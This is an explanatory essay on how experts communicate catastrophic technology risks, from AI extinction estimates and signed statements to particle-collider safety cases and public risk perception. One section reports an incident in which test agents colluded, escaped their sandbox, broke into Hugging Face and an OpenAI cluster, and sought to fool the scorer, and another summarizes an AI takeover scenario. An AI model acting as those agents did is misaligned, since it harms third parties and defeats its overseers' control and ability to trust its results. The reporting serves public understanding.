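# Communicating catastrophic technology risk to legislators, courts and the general public

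## Why catastrophic technology risks are hard to convey

Communicating catastrophic technology risk means telling people outside a technical field, in a form they can act on, that a technology might cause a disaster larger than any it has caused so far. Nuclear physicists, chemists and critics of particle colliders have given such warnings, and in recent years artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have given the most. The work is similar to ordinary risk communication, such as cigarette labels and hurricane alerts, except that there are no past victims to count. The warnings are addressed to the general public, legislators and courts, and one that persuades one of these audiences can give the others nothing they can act on.

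A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills very many people or does damage on a national or global scale. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because the survivors could rebuild. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which popularized the term, also counted outcomes that leave people alive but permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could become. Congress adopted a narrower definition in 2022. The U.S. Code defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide, such as pandemics, nuclear war, and accidental or intentional threats from emerging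 technologies. An AI takeover that spared everyone's life would therefore be existential under Bostrom's definition but not under Congress's, so a witness and a senator can use the same word in a hearing and mean different things. Statutes on particular technologies set their own numerical thresholds.

### The missing accident record

Most decisions about safety start from a count. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that 36,640 people died in traffic in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven (*Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*). At that rate, 9,000 cars each driven 10,000 miles a year lead to about one death a year. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Counts also show whether a remedy works. Fatal airline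 accidents fell from one for every 3.5 million flights ten years ago to one for every 5.6 million over the past five years.

A disaster that has never happened has no past cases from which to calculate a rate, and no one would survive extinction to record it. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) illustrates how the estimate then depends on one's view of probability. A frequentist, who takes a probability to be a rate observed in data, may argue that an event absent from the data has probability zero. A Bayesian, who takes it to be a degree of belief, starts from a prior estimate and ends with a number above zero. Few careful frequentists would conclude from a short record that the probability is zero, however, because ten years without a disaster are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly chance as high as 26%.

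Experts can estimate the risk of some disasters that nobody has witnessed because past ones left traces. From records of asteroid impacts, they put the yearly chance of a very large one at roughly one in a billion, a figure cited in *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008). Bostrom's later essay *Existential Risk* uses such evidence to argue that natural hazards are very unlikely to end our species within a century, and contrasts them with new technological threats that "we have no track record of surviving".

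Engineers can also estimate the risk of a disaster without records of past disasters if they have failure records for the parts. A nuclear engineer draws a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of pumps, valves and power supplies could combine into a meltdown. If a meltdown requires two independent pumps to fail, and each fails one time in a thousand when needed, the chance of both failing is one in a million. This is much harder for AI, because developers train a system on data instead of assembling it from parts they understand. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds that historical data are lacking and that outside researchers often have no access to the systems. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), experts dispute even the structure of the scenarios, which amounts to disagreeing about how to draw the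 tree before anyone estimates a probability.

Without large statistical trials, estimates of AI risk rest on expert judgment. The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), thinks this is less unusual than it sounds. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no such trials either, and Price argues that anyone choosing between options, including doing nothing, has to work with rough estimates. He calls the difference from AI one of degree, but that difference matters because the *Challenger* engineers could point to seals damaged on earlier flights.

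Judgment enters reassurances as well as warnings. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, Ord and colleagues point out, it gives the chance on condition that its own argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total then comes to just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. The first of those assumptions is probably generous: Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them faced the scrutiny of the top tier. The second has no such support, and they concede that it is usually the harder one to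 estimate. The formula shows that a tiny number deserves little trust by itself, but it cannot tell a listener how much larger the true number is.

### What each audience has to decide

Suppose an expert says, "This technology has a 1 in 100 chance of killing millions." If the number at risk is 3.7 million, the expected toll is 37,000 deaths, equal to the US road toll for 2025. Hardly anyone will see the two risks as equivalent, because road deaths happen every year, while the catastrophe has a 99 in 100 chance of never happening. The expert also hasn't said whether the estimate covers this year or this century, what event would cause the deaths, or what could be done about it.

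A member of the public has to decide whether to worry about a catastrophic technology and whether to do anything about it, and can easily worry without acting. A driver who worries about crashes can buy a safer car, but someone who believes an expert's warning can at most vote, give money, call a representative or join a protest, and each of these has a small and invisible effect. Many will sensibly look first at who is speaking and whether other experts agree.

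A legislator who is told that a technology has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe has to decide whether to spend time and votes on it, and will eventually ask to see a bill. The estimate doesn't establish which companies the bill should cover, what they must do, who will check, what the penalty is, or which constituents will object. Legislators can also expect little credit for acting, because if the disaster never comes, no one can show that the law prevented it. Ordering a study is an easy response. Congress did this in 2022, when it told the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess global catastrophic risk and report every ten years.

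A judge cannot respond to a warning of a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe until somebody brings a case, and then asks whether that party has a claim under existing law and what proof is admissible. In US federal courts a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete, imminent injury that the court could remedy. A danger to all of humanity singles out no plaintiff, and a 1 in 100 chance at some unstated date hardly looks imminent, so a judge who finds the warning persuasive may still have to dismiss the suit. If the case goes ahead, the judge will want to know how the expert arrived at 1 in 100, and will probably hear from another expert with a different figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes the same difficulty with reassuring estimates. A physicist put the odds of a black-hole disaster at a particle collider below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance that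 such an estimate is mistaken is far larger.

### The Hugging Face incident

Legislators, courts and the general public have had one real event to react to. It was a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' instructions in ways they fail to prevent or stop.

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, each AI agent (a model that works through a task by itself, step by step) received a program with a known weakness and had to produce a hidden piece of data, the "flag", to prove it had broken in. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards for the test, but intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The test's designers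 had unintentionally made some of these impossible.

Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal system. The AI evaluation group METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety organization. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On July 11 the agents broke into its servers and obtained some private data and credentials. Between July 13 and 19 they turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of one research cluster.

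Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know whose it was. It had found no tampering with the public models on its site. OpenAI's alarm went off three days after the disclosure, and on July 21 OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. One of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board as early as late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know what that meant.

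Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* reported OpenAI's first explanation in July, that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR found that they could generate the flags within hours of meeting on the message board. But they worried about the automated scorer, which they expected to check how they had obtained a flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. In its August report, OpenAI still called looking up solutions "a primary driver", but agreed that most agents already had the flag and that many continued because of the scorer. By then the two accounts differed mostly in emphasis. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents had obtained their flags, so the attack could not have raised any agent's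 score.

Commentators disagree about what kind of failure this was. Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, told SC Media that the incident was less about models "going rogue" than about the infrastructure and controls around them. OpenAI's follow-up tests partly support him, since they showed that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the setup its customers use. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident* argues the opposite, that playing the event down as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue misses the point. According to METR, over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began joined in, although they recognized that it was unethical and outside their task. A few refused. Poor controls explain how the agents got out, but not why so many of them tried. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and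 other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the matter as a security issue, and it now treats it as misalignment too.

METR's independence was limited because OpenAI chose the dates under review and could redact anything not yet public. METR's three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and left much of the reading to AI tools that they call often unreliable. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report also omits the exact prompt its staff gave the agents. The largest gap for anyone worried about catastrophe is that the investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and one of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it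 might be the last one. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident, and focus groups have discussed it. Experts can now point to a documented loss of control, but they still have to argue that such a loss could lead to millions of deaths.

### Concern, salience and ways of measuring them

A warning can raise concern about a risk without raising its salience. Concern is the worry people express when asked about a subject, and salience is how high the subject ranks among everything they care about. A voter may tell an interviewer that she is very worried about AI and, an hour later, name prices, health care and crime as the country's most important problems. Both answers are sincere. Politicians have good reason to care more about salience, since a worry that ranks twelfth rarely changes a vote.

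Researchers study these reactions in several ways, and one method's results can't replace another's. In a poll, they ask a sample of people the same questions to measure what they think at that moment. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about plus or minus three percentage points. A poll can show that 60% of adults worry about the risk the expert described, but not that the expert's sentence caused the worry.

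Researchers can test how messages affect support for a law with a survey experiment, which randomly assigns people to read different messages and compares their answers. Half the sample might read that the technology could kill millions and the other half that it could put them out of work, before everyone says whether they support the law. Because the groups are random, a large enough difference in support can be attributed to the messages. With 500 people in each group, the difference must be about six percentage points, so a small study can easily miss a real effect. Participants have also agreed to read the message, have probably heard no reply to it, and answer within minutes, with no consequences for themselves.

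A field experiment randomly varies what people receive in their ordinary lives or work and measures what they do. A researcher might email one of two versions of the warning to 500 state legislators and count who replies or accepts a meeting. This measures real behavior, but the samples are often too small to settle much. If one version had a 10% reply rate and the other 14%, the difference could easily be due to chance. A reply is also only weak evidence of how a legislator will vote.

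## How experts put a catastrophic risk into words and numbers

AI researchers have described catastrophic risk in four main forms: a short statement that many people sign, a probability, a verbal estimate such as "high risk", and a written scenario. Each leaves out something a listener needs, and journalists and campaigners often drop more when they repeat it. Physicists had a related problem with very small numbers when they had to reassure the public about particle colliders.

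### Signed statements

The best-known warning about AI is a single sentence from May 2023. The *Statement on AI Risk*, published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed. It explained that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to make public how many of them shared that concern.

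The sentence could attract so many signers because it is short. It doesn't say how AI might cause extinction, when, or how likely that is, so people who disagree on those points could all sign it. Someone who puts the chance at 1% can sign alongside someone who puts it at 50%, so the list is evidence of how many experts worry but not of how much. Signing also doesn't commit anyone to anything, and three chief executives could sign and go on building the systems in question. The comparison with nuclear war is easy to misread too. The signers endorsed a claim about priorities, but the headline on the Center's press release described a risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about the size of the risk.

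The next large statement, released on October 22, 2025, by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, though the institute's definition only requires AI that outperforms all humans at most of them. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in", according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). Hinton and Bengio signed again, along with Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry and a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The institute later reported almost 65,000 signatures. Its lists of prominent signers include researchers at OpenAI,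 Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but none of the three chief executives who signed in 2023, apparently because this statement added a demand that they would have had to obey.

A legislator who wanted to enact the statement would have to decide who declares that a consensus exists and how to measure buy-in. It would also be hard to tell when a company has begun developing a prohibited system, because nobody knows a system's abilities until it has been trained. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a requirement for adequate safety measures. That is milder than the word "prohibition" suggests, so legislators would have to specify which they mean.

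### Probabilities and the time they cover

A probability tells a listener more than a signature does, provided it comes with a period. A risk that stays at p per year for n years adds up to

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

because humanity has to get through every one of the n years. At 1% a year for ten years the total is 9.6%, and at 3% a year it is 26%. So "1% a year" and "10% a decade" are nearly the same estimate, though the second sounds ten times worse. Over a century, 1% a year comes to 63%.

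The time period in a risk estimate is easily misreported. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that there was a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. The main text of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives his estimate correctly, but the summary at the top attributes it to several researchers and changes the period to "this decade". If the decade ends in 2030, a little over four years were left, which raises the implied annual risk from about 1% to about 2.4%.

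The annual risk doesn't have to be constant, either. Paul Christiano, who once led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. That month he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). A steady 4% a year would give only 11.5% over three years, so his figures imply a risk of nearly 6% in each of the second and third years. The formula also stops being useful if the danger is concentrated in one event. If the main danger is that the first superintelligence escapes control, the risk falls sharply once that moment passes safely, and it makes no sense to extend 4% a year over a century, which gives 98%.

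Researchers have surveyed experts in the hope that many estimates will be more reliable than one. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes several early attempts. In a survey from 2012 to 2014, people in the philosophy of AI and similarly speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, and technical researchers put it at around 7%. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett later surveyed people who work on AI safety and governance. The median answer was about 10% for a catastrophe at any time, about 5% for the next 50 years, and about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent one. Individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. One would expect high estimates from people who had made the danger their career. Surveys of a broader range of researchers may also skew high, because those who think the question is silly are less likely to reply.

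Answers also depend on the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. The two random groups may have happened to differ, but more likely, naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

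### What "high risk" means

In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" but did not put a single number on it. He explained that he had no quantitative model and no reference class (a set of comparable past cases), so any number would only express someone's opinion. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. The transcript appears in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

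A word such as "high" has no agreed meaning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change tried to fix this by attaching a probability range to each of its phrases. "Very unlikely" stands for a chance below 10%, and "very likely" for one above 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave volunteers sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities they conveyed. The volunteers took "very unlikely" to mean well over 10% and "very likely" to mean well under 90%. Letting them consult the panel's table of ranges did not eliminate these misreadings. Printing the range next to the phrase in the sentence helped more.

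AI researchers have no table that matches words to probabilities. Someone who takes Christiano's "high risk" to mean more than 50% may be far above what he had in mind, since in September he had given 15% for the same three years. But he may have become more worried since then. He told his audience that his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress had risen from 50% to about two thirds in two months.

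His other estimates are hard to compare because they concern different events. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), the blogger thezvi quotes another, a 1 in 3 chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Assumption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Catastrophic loss of control | One year | None reported | Infobae |
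| 15% | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years | None reported | Infobae |
| "High risk" | AI takeover | Three years | Realistic policy responses | Christiano and Wiblin |
| "Something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | None given | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | Christiano and Wiblin |
| 1 in 3 | AI able to overthrow a government | One year | No slowdown | thezvi |

The last figure covers what AI systems could do, but not whether they would do it. The coin flip is the estimate people are most likely to repeat, and it has already been repeated without its condition. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the lectures on his podcast, first says that the risk may be as high as 50% without significant additional precautions. A few lines later he talks about driving it "down from 50%", as though that were the current risk. Christiano had said he hoped the probability was much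 lower.

Christiano's remark that, for most people in the room, the most likely reason they will die is an AI accident drew the most attention. It means only that an AI accident is more likely to kill them than any other single cause, though it can sound close to a prediction that they will die that way. Heart disease accounts for roughly 22% of deaths in the United States, so an AI accident would become the leading cause for an average American at a probability of about 18%. Christiano's 15% over three years, plus some risk later on, would be enough. *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, a report from Romania's Antena 3, turned the remark into a warning that many people will most likely die in the near future, which he did not say.

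### Written scenarios

Explaining how a disaster would come about takes more than a number or an adjective. *Експерт от OpenAI*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, summarizes one path that Christiano outlined in his lectures. In it, AI systems first take control of a single company, then spread through the internet, take over other organizations and win people to their side, until humans no longer control the systems they depend on. In his view, the agents that broke into Hugging Face and then into OpenAI's own network followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, mainly lacking the ambition to take over fully and the idea that humans were obstacles.

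A scenario gives critics something specific to dispute, but it is a poor guide to probability. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a 33% chance. A reader who finds every step believable may well overestimate that chance. A reader can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss the danger because one step seems absurd, although other paths might lead to the same outcome. Antena 3 reports that the researcher Gary Marcus accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out. Marcus's claim covers every path, so refuting Christiano's story would not be enough to establish it.

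Experts disagree about the steps that lead to a conclusion about risk. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Opposing speakers mostly accepted the same current facts but disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what.

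One of the pairs is Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the danger is manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace, as they have with earlier technologies, and imagines personal AI assistants that block manipulative AI much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that lasting safety would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century without a bug, and that there would be no second attempt after an existential failure. A listener who hears only that Yampolskiy's risk estimate is high and LeCun's is low won't know that they disagree about whether people could recover from early failures.

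The method is limited because the podcast attracts a particular kind of guest and because the models had to infer at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions. Two human coders checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers. The basic finding is still plausible, because earlier researchers who brought opposing experts together for months of discussion, which produced little agreement, also found that the experts disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts.

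### When a reassuring argument is wrong

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people feared that it would produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of quarks that could turn the matter it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists replied that similar collisions already occur in nature. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, and stars would explode more often than they do if such collisions in space produced dangerous strangelets. Each group used these observations to calculate an upper limit on the risk.

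Ord and colleagues object that a reported risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and their objection applies directly to these limits. They point out that one of the collider papers needed around 30 steps to reach a risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The possibility of error would then matter more than the calculated risk, unless the risk of catastrophe if the argument were flawed was below about 1 in 1.5 million.

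A risk estimate can be wrong because the theory, the model or the calculation fails. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete. He estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because physicists did not yet know that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. For calculation errors, the best data come from hospitals, where staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on them.

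The collider argument did have a gap. Five years after the machine started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived. They repaired the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit. A flaw in a safety argument means that the first figure deserved less confidence than it received, but it doesn't show that the activity is dangerous.

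The remedy is a second, independent argument. Suppose two such arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Both will be flawed one time in a million, and if the risk in that case is one in a thousand, the possibility of error adds only one in a billion, against one in a million for a single argument. The safety case for CERN's Large Hadron Collider has this structure. Its main paper argues that any black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge and so be stopped in ordinary stars, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see. But according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster came from a spoken remark, and physicists have published no such calculation.

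Warnings are much less sensitive to this correction. Ord and colleagues note that it might move a stated 10% to 10.001%. The correction can also lower a high estimate. If an argument for a 10% risk has an even chance of being wrong, and the risk is 1% if it is wrong, the total is 5.5%. That nearly halves the estimate, but few governments would treat a 5.5% chance of catastrophe differently from a 10% one.

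### A tiny risk multiplied by everyone

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the mathematical physicist Kent (2003) accepted the limits on the risk from the Brookhaven collider for the sake of argument and multiplied them by the world's population of six billion. The group with links to CERN had put the risk over the collider's ten-year life below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million, which allows up to 120 expected deaths. The other group's least favorable case allowed a risk of about 10⁻⁵, or 60,000 expected deaths. In the first version of its report, that group had set the limit for this case ten times higher and called it "a comfortable margin of error".

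Kent's multiplication is correct, and so is his objection to the CERN group's claim that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. A risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per decade comes to 63% over 50 million decades. His paper does contain two slips. In a note added in 2015, he says he had earlier doubled one of the limits by mistake. The same note gives 1 in 36,788 as the tightest limit that one line of reasoning could support, but the number he needs, 10⁻⁴ divided by e, is 0.000036788, or 1 in 27,183. Neither slip affects his conclusion, but they are good evidence for what Ord and colleagues say about calculations.

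Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the global population. Kent answers that a society that dislikes risk should regard a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people as at least as bad as the certain death of 120 people. He thinks no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill that many.

However, sixty thousand is a limit, not a forecast. It reflects the largest risk that the evidence fails to rule out, and Kent says the true risk may be zero. The Brookhaven reviewers, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, make the same point in their revised *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, where they rely on established physics to exclude a catastrophe and treat the Moon as supporting evidence. Kent accepts that kind of case but objects that the public heard a different one. As he understands it, the US government approved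 the collider partly on the basis of the original report, and nobody sought a new approval after the revision.

The reviewers also declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Kent notes that British radiation rules do not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. The same limit on expected deaths would require the yearly risk of killing everyone to be below about 10⁻¹⁵. Some people involved in the collider decision suggested comparing the risk with that of extinction by an asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ a year, which is a million times more permissive. Kent replies that an unavoidable natural risk does not justify adding an avoidable one. Critics can answer that a standard of 10⁻¹⁵ ignores the benefits of research and might stop many other activities. Without an agreed threshold, words like "tiny" and "high" are ambiguous.

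### Whether such numbers can guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A forecaster can derive a probability from similar past events, from a tested theory, or from judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are no similar past events or tested theory for AI extinction, and that nobody can check a forecaster's judgment about events this rare. A good record of forecasting elections doesn't show that someone can tell a 0.1% risk from a 10% one. Putting a number on the guess makes it look like a measurement. They recommend that governments choose policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible.

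One historical case supports the complaint about false precision. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said in 1959 that he would have halted the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had exceeded three in a million, and that calculations had put the chance slightly lower. Kent found no probability in the Los Alamos analysis and asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, about the figure. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and thought it far too large.

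Christiano agrees that no model or reference class supports a number, but concludes that people should still act at once. The disagreement is over what to do when every estimate is poor. Price replies that even doing nothing rests on rough estimates. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* he also considers the objection known as Pascal's mugging, which holds that if a tiny probability of enormous harm justifies action, anyone could block anything by imagining a large enough harm. He answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. This won't satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust those probabilities.

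Ord and colleagues have a better answer to Pascal's mugging. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two worries cancel. A warning therefore has to include a reason why one choice is more dangerous than the other. For AI, the scenarios and the Hugging Face incident provide part of that reason without any number.

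How much the spread of estimates matters depends on the policy. Suppose a safety rule would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would kill a million people, and its cost is justified if it prevents more than 500 expected deaths. The rule then makes sense at any risk above 0.1%, the lowest answer in the survey of safety researchers. A stricter rule that was equally effective but had to prevent more than 100,000 expected deaths to justify its cost would make sense only at a risk above 20%, so the median respondent would oppose it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strong only against costly measures that need a high estimate to justify them.

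### Who gives the warning

Many of the people who warn about AI also build it. A listener may reasonably ask why a company keeps making a product it believes could end humanity, or suspect that the warning is a kind of advertisement, since only a very powerful product could be so dangerous. The suspicion is hard to refute because a cynical executive would sign the same statement as a sincere one.

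The evidence from September 2026 doesn't fit well with the theory that these warnings are advertising. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns*. The L.A. Times reported that Coxon said the companies were playing down the power of what they were building, whereas an advertiser would play it up. Someone who gives up a job to issue a warning also has less to gain from it. Paul Christiano's position was more awkward, because he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control while joining the OpenAI Foundation's board. He said that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.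 He asked people to judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results", Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

Groups that don't sell AI also have interests. According to Infobae, the technology site Gizmodo remarked that urgency helps some safety organizations raise money, though it thought it cynical to consider only that motive. Such groups can also overstate their case. When the Future of Life Institute released the superintelligence statement, its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The institute's poll had found that 5% supported the current unregulated development, and Tegmark apparently counted everyone else, including people with no opinion, as opponents of a race.

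Reassurances from experts with a stake in the technology raise the same doubt. The physicists who vouched for the safety of the Brookhaven collider belonged to the profession that wanted to use it. Kent proposed that society agree on acceptable limits before an experiment is planned, and that experts with no stake in it take part in the debate. Such a debate is harder to arrange for AI because, as Christiano complained in Toronto, the companies hold the key information.

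## How people judge small chances of enormous losses

Kent judged the risk from the Brookhaven collider by multiplying a tiny probability by the number of people alive. Few people outside technical fields judge risks that way. Since the 1970s psychologists have asked volunteers to rate hazards, say what they would pay to avoid them, and give money to victims. The volunteers' responses often depend more on how a danger feels and how easily they can picture it than on its size.

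### Dread and death counts

In the late 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups to rate the risk of dying from 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, handguns and nuclear power. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and scaled the rest against it, so a rating of 200 meant twenty times the risk. They reported in *Rating the Risks* (1979) that experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each item caused in a year, while laypeople's ratings were only moderately related to it. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, ranked nuclear power first, and the experts ranked it 20th.

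The League members did not think nuclear power killed many people in an average year, but they worried about a disastrous one. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths, and put the odds against it at about two million to one in any given year. Much of the disagreement was therefore about a disaster that had not happened, so death counts could not settle it.

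The volunteers also rated each item on nine characteristics, such as how new it was, whether people took the risk voluntarily, and whether they dreaded it. The volunteers' own estimates of deaths, together with their ratings of dread and of how likely a mishap was to be fatal, predicted the lay ratings of risk almost perfectly. None of the nine characteristics was related to the experts' ratings of risk. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions behind many correlated ratings, to reduce the nine characteristics to two. "Dread risk" covers hazards that seem catastrophic, fatal and uncontrollable, and "unknown risk" covers those that are new, slow to show their effects and poorly understood. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic concluded that dread risk matters more, and that the more people dread a hazard, the more strictly they want the government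 to regulate it.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The ranking of the risks had hardly changed (rank correlation 0.83), and dread mattered more than before. But the link between perceived risk and demand for safety had disappeared. In the original study, people wanted the biggest reductions in the risks they rated highest, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. The new correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, which could easily be chance. Participants rated handguns the riskiest item but, on average, found that risk acceptable. They also wanted skiing to become seven to twelve times safer, so a few extreme answers may have distorted the averages. Even so, campaigners can't assume that people who rate a technology as very risky will want a law against it.

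Sokolowska and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, had 382 people rate a list of risks that included newer worries such as fake news. The two dimensions again described the group averages well but individuals' ratings only modestly. They may help predict how the public will rank a new technology, but they are a poor guide to how one senator or juror will react.

People in that study also tended to see an activity as either risky and useless or safe and useful. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2021) confirmed the pattern for three technologies in two large studies. The usual explanation is that people judge both risk and benefit from a general feeling of liking or disliking. If so, people who like AI because they find chatbots useful will be harder to convince of its risks. However, emphasizing a technology's low benefits did not make people think it riskier.

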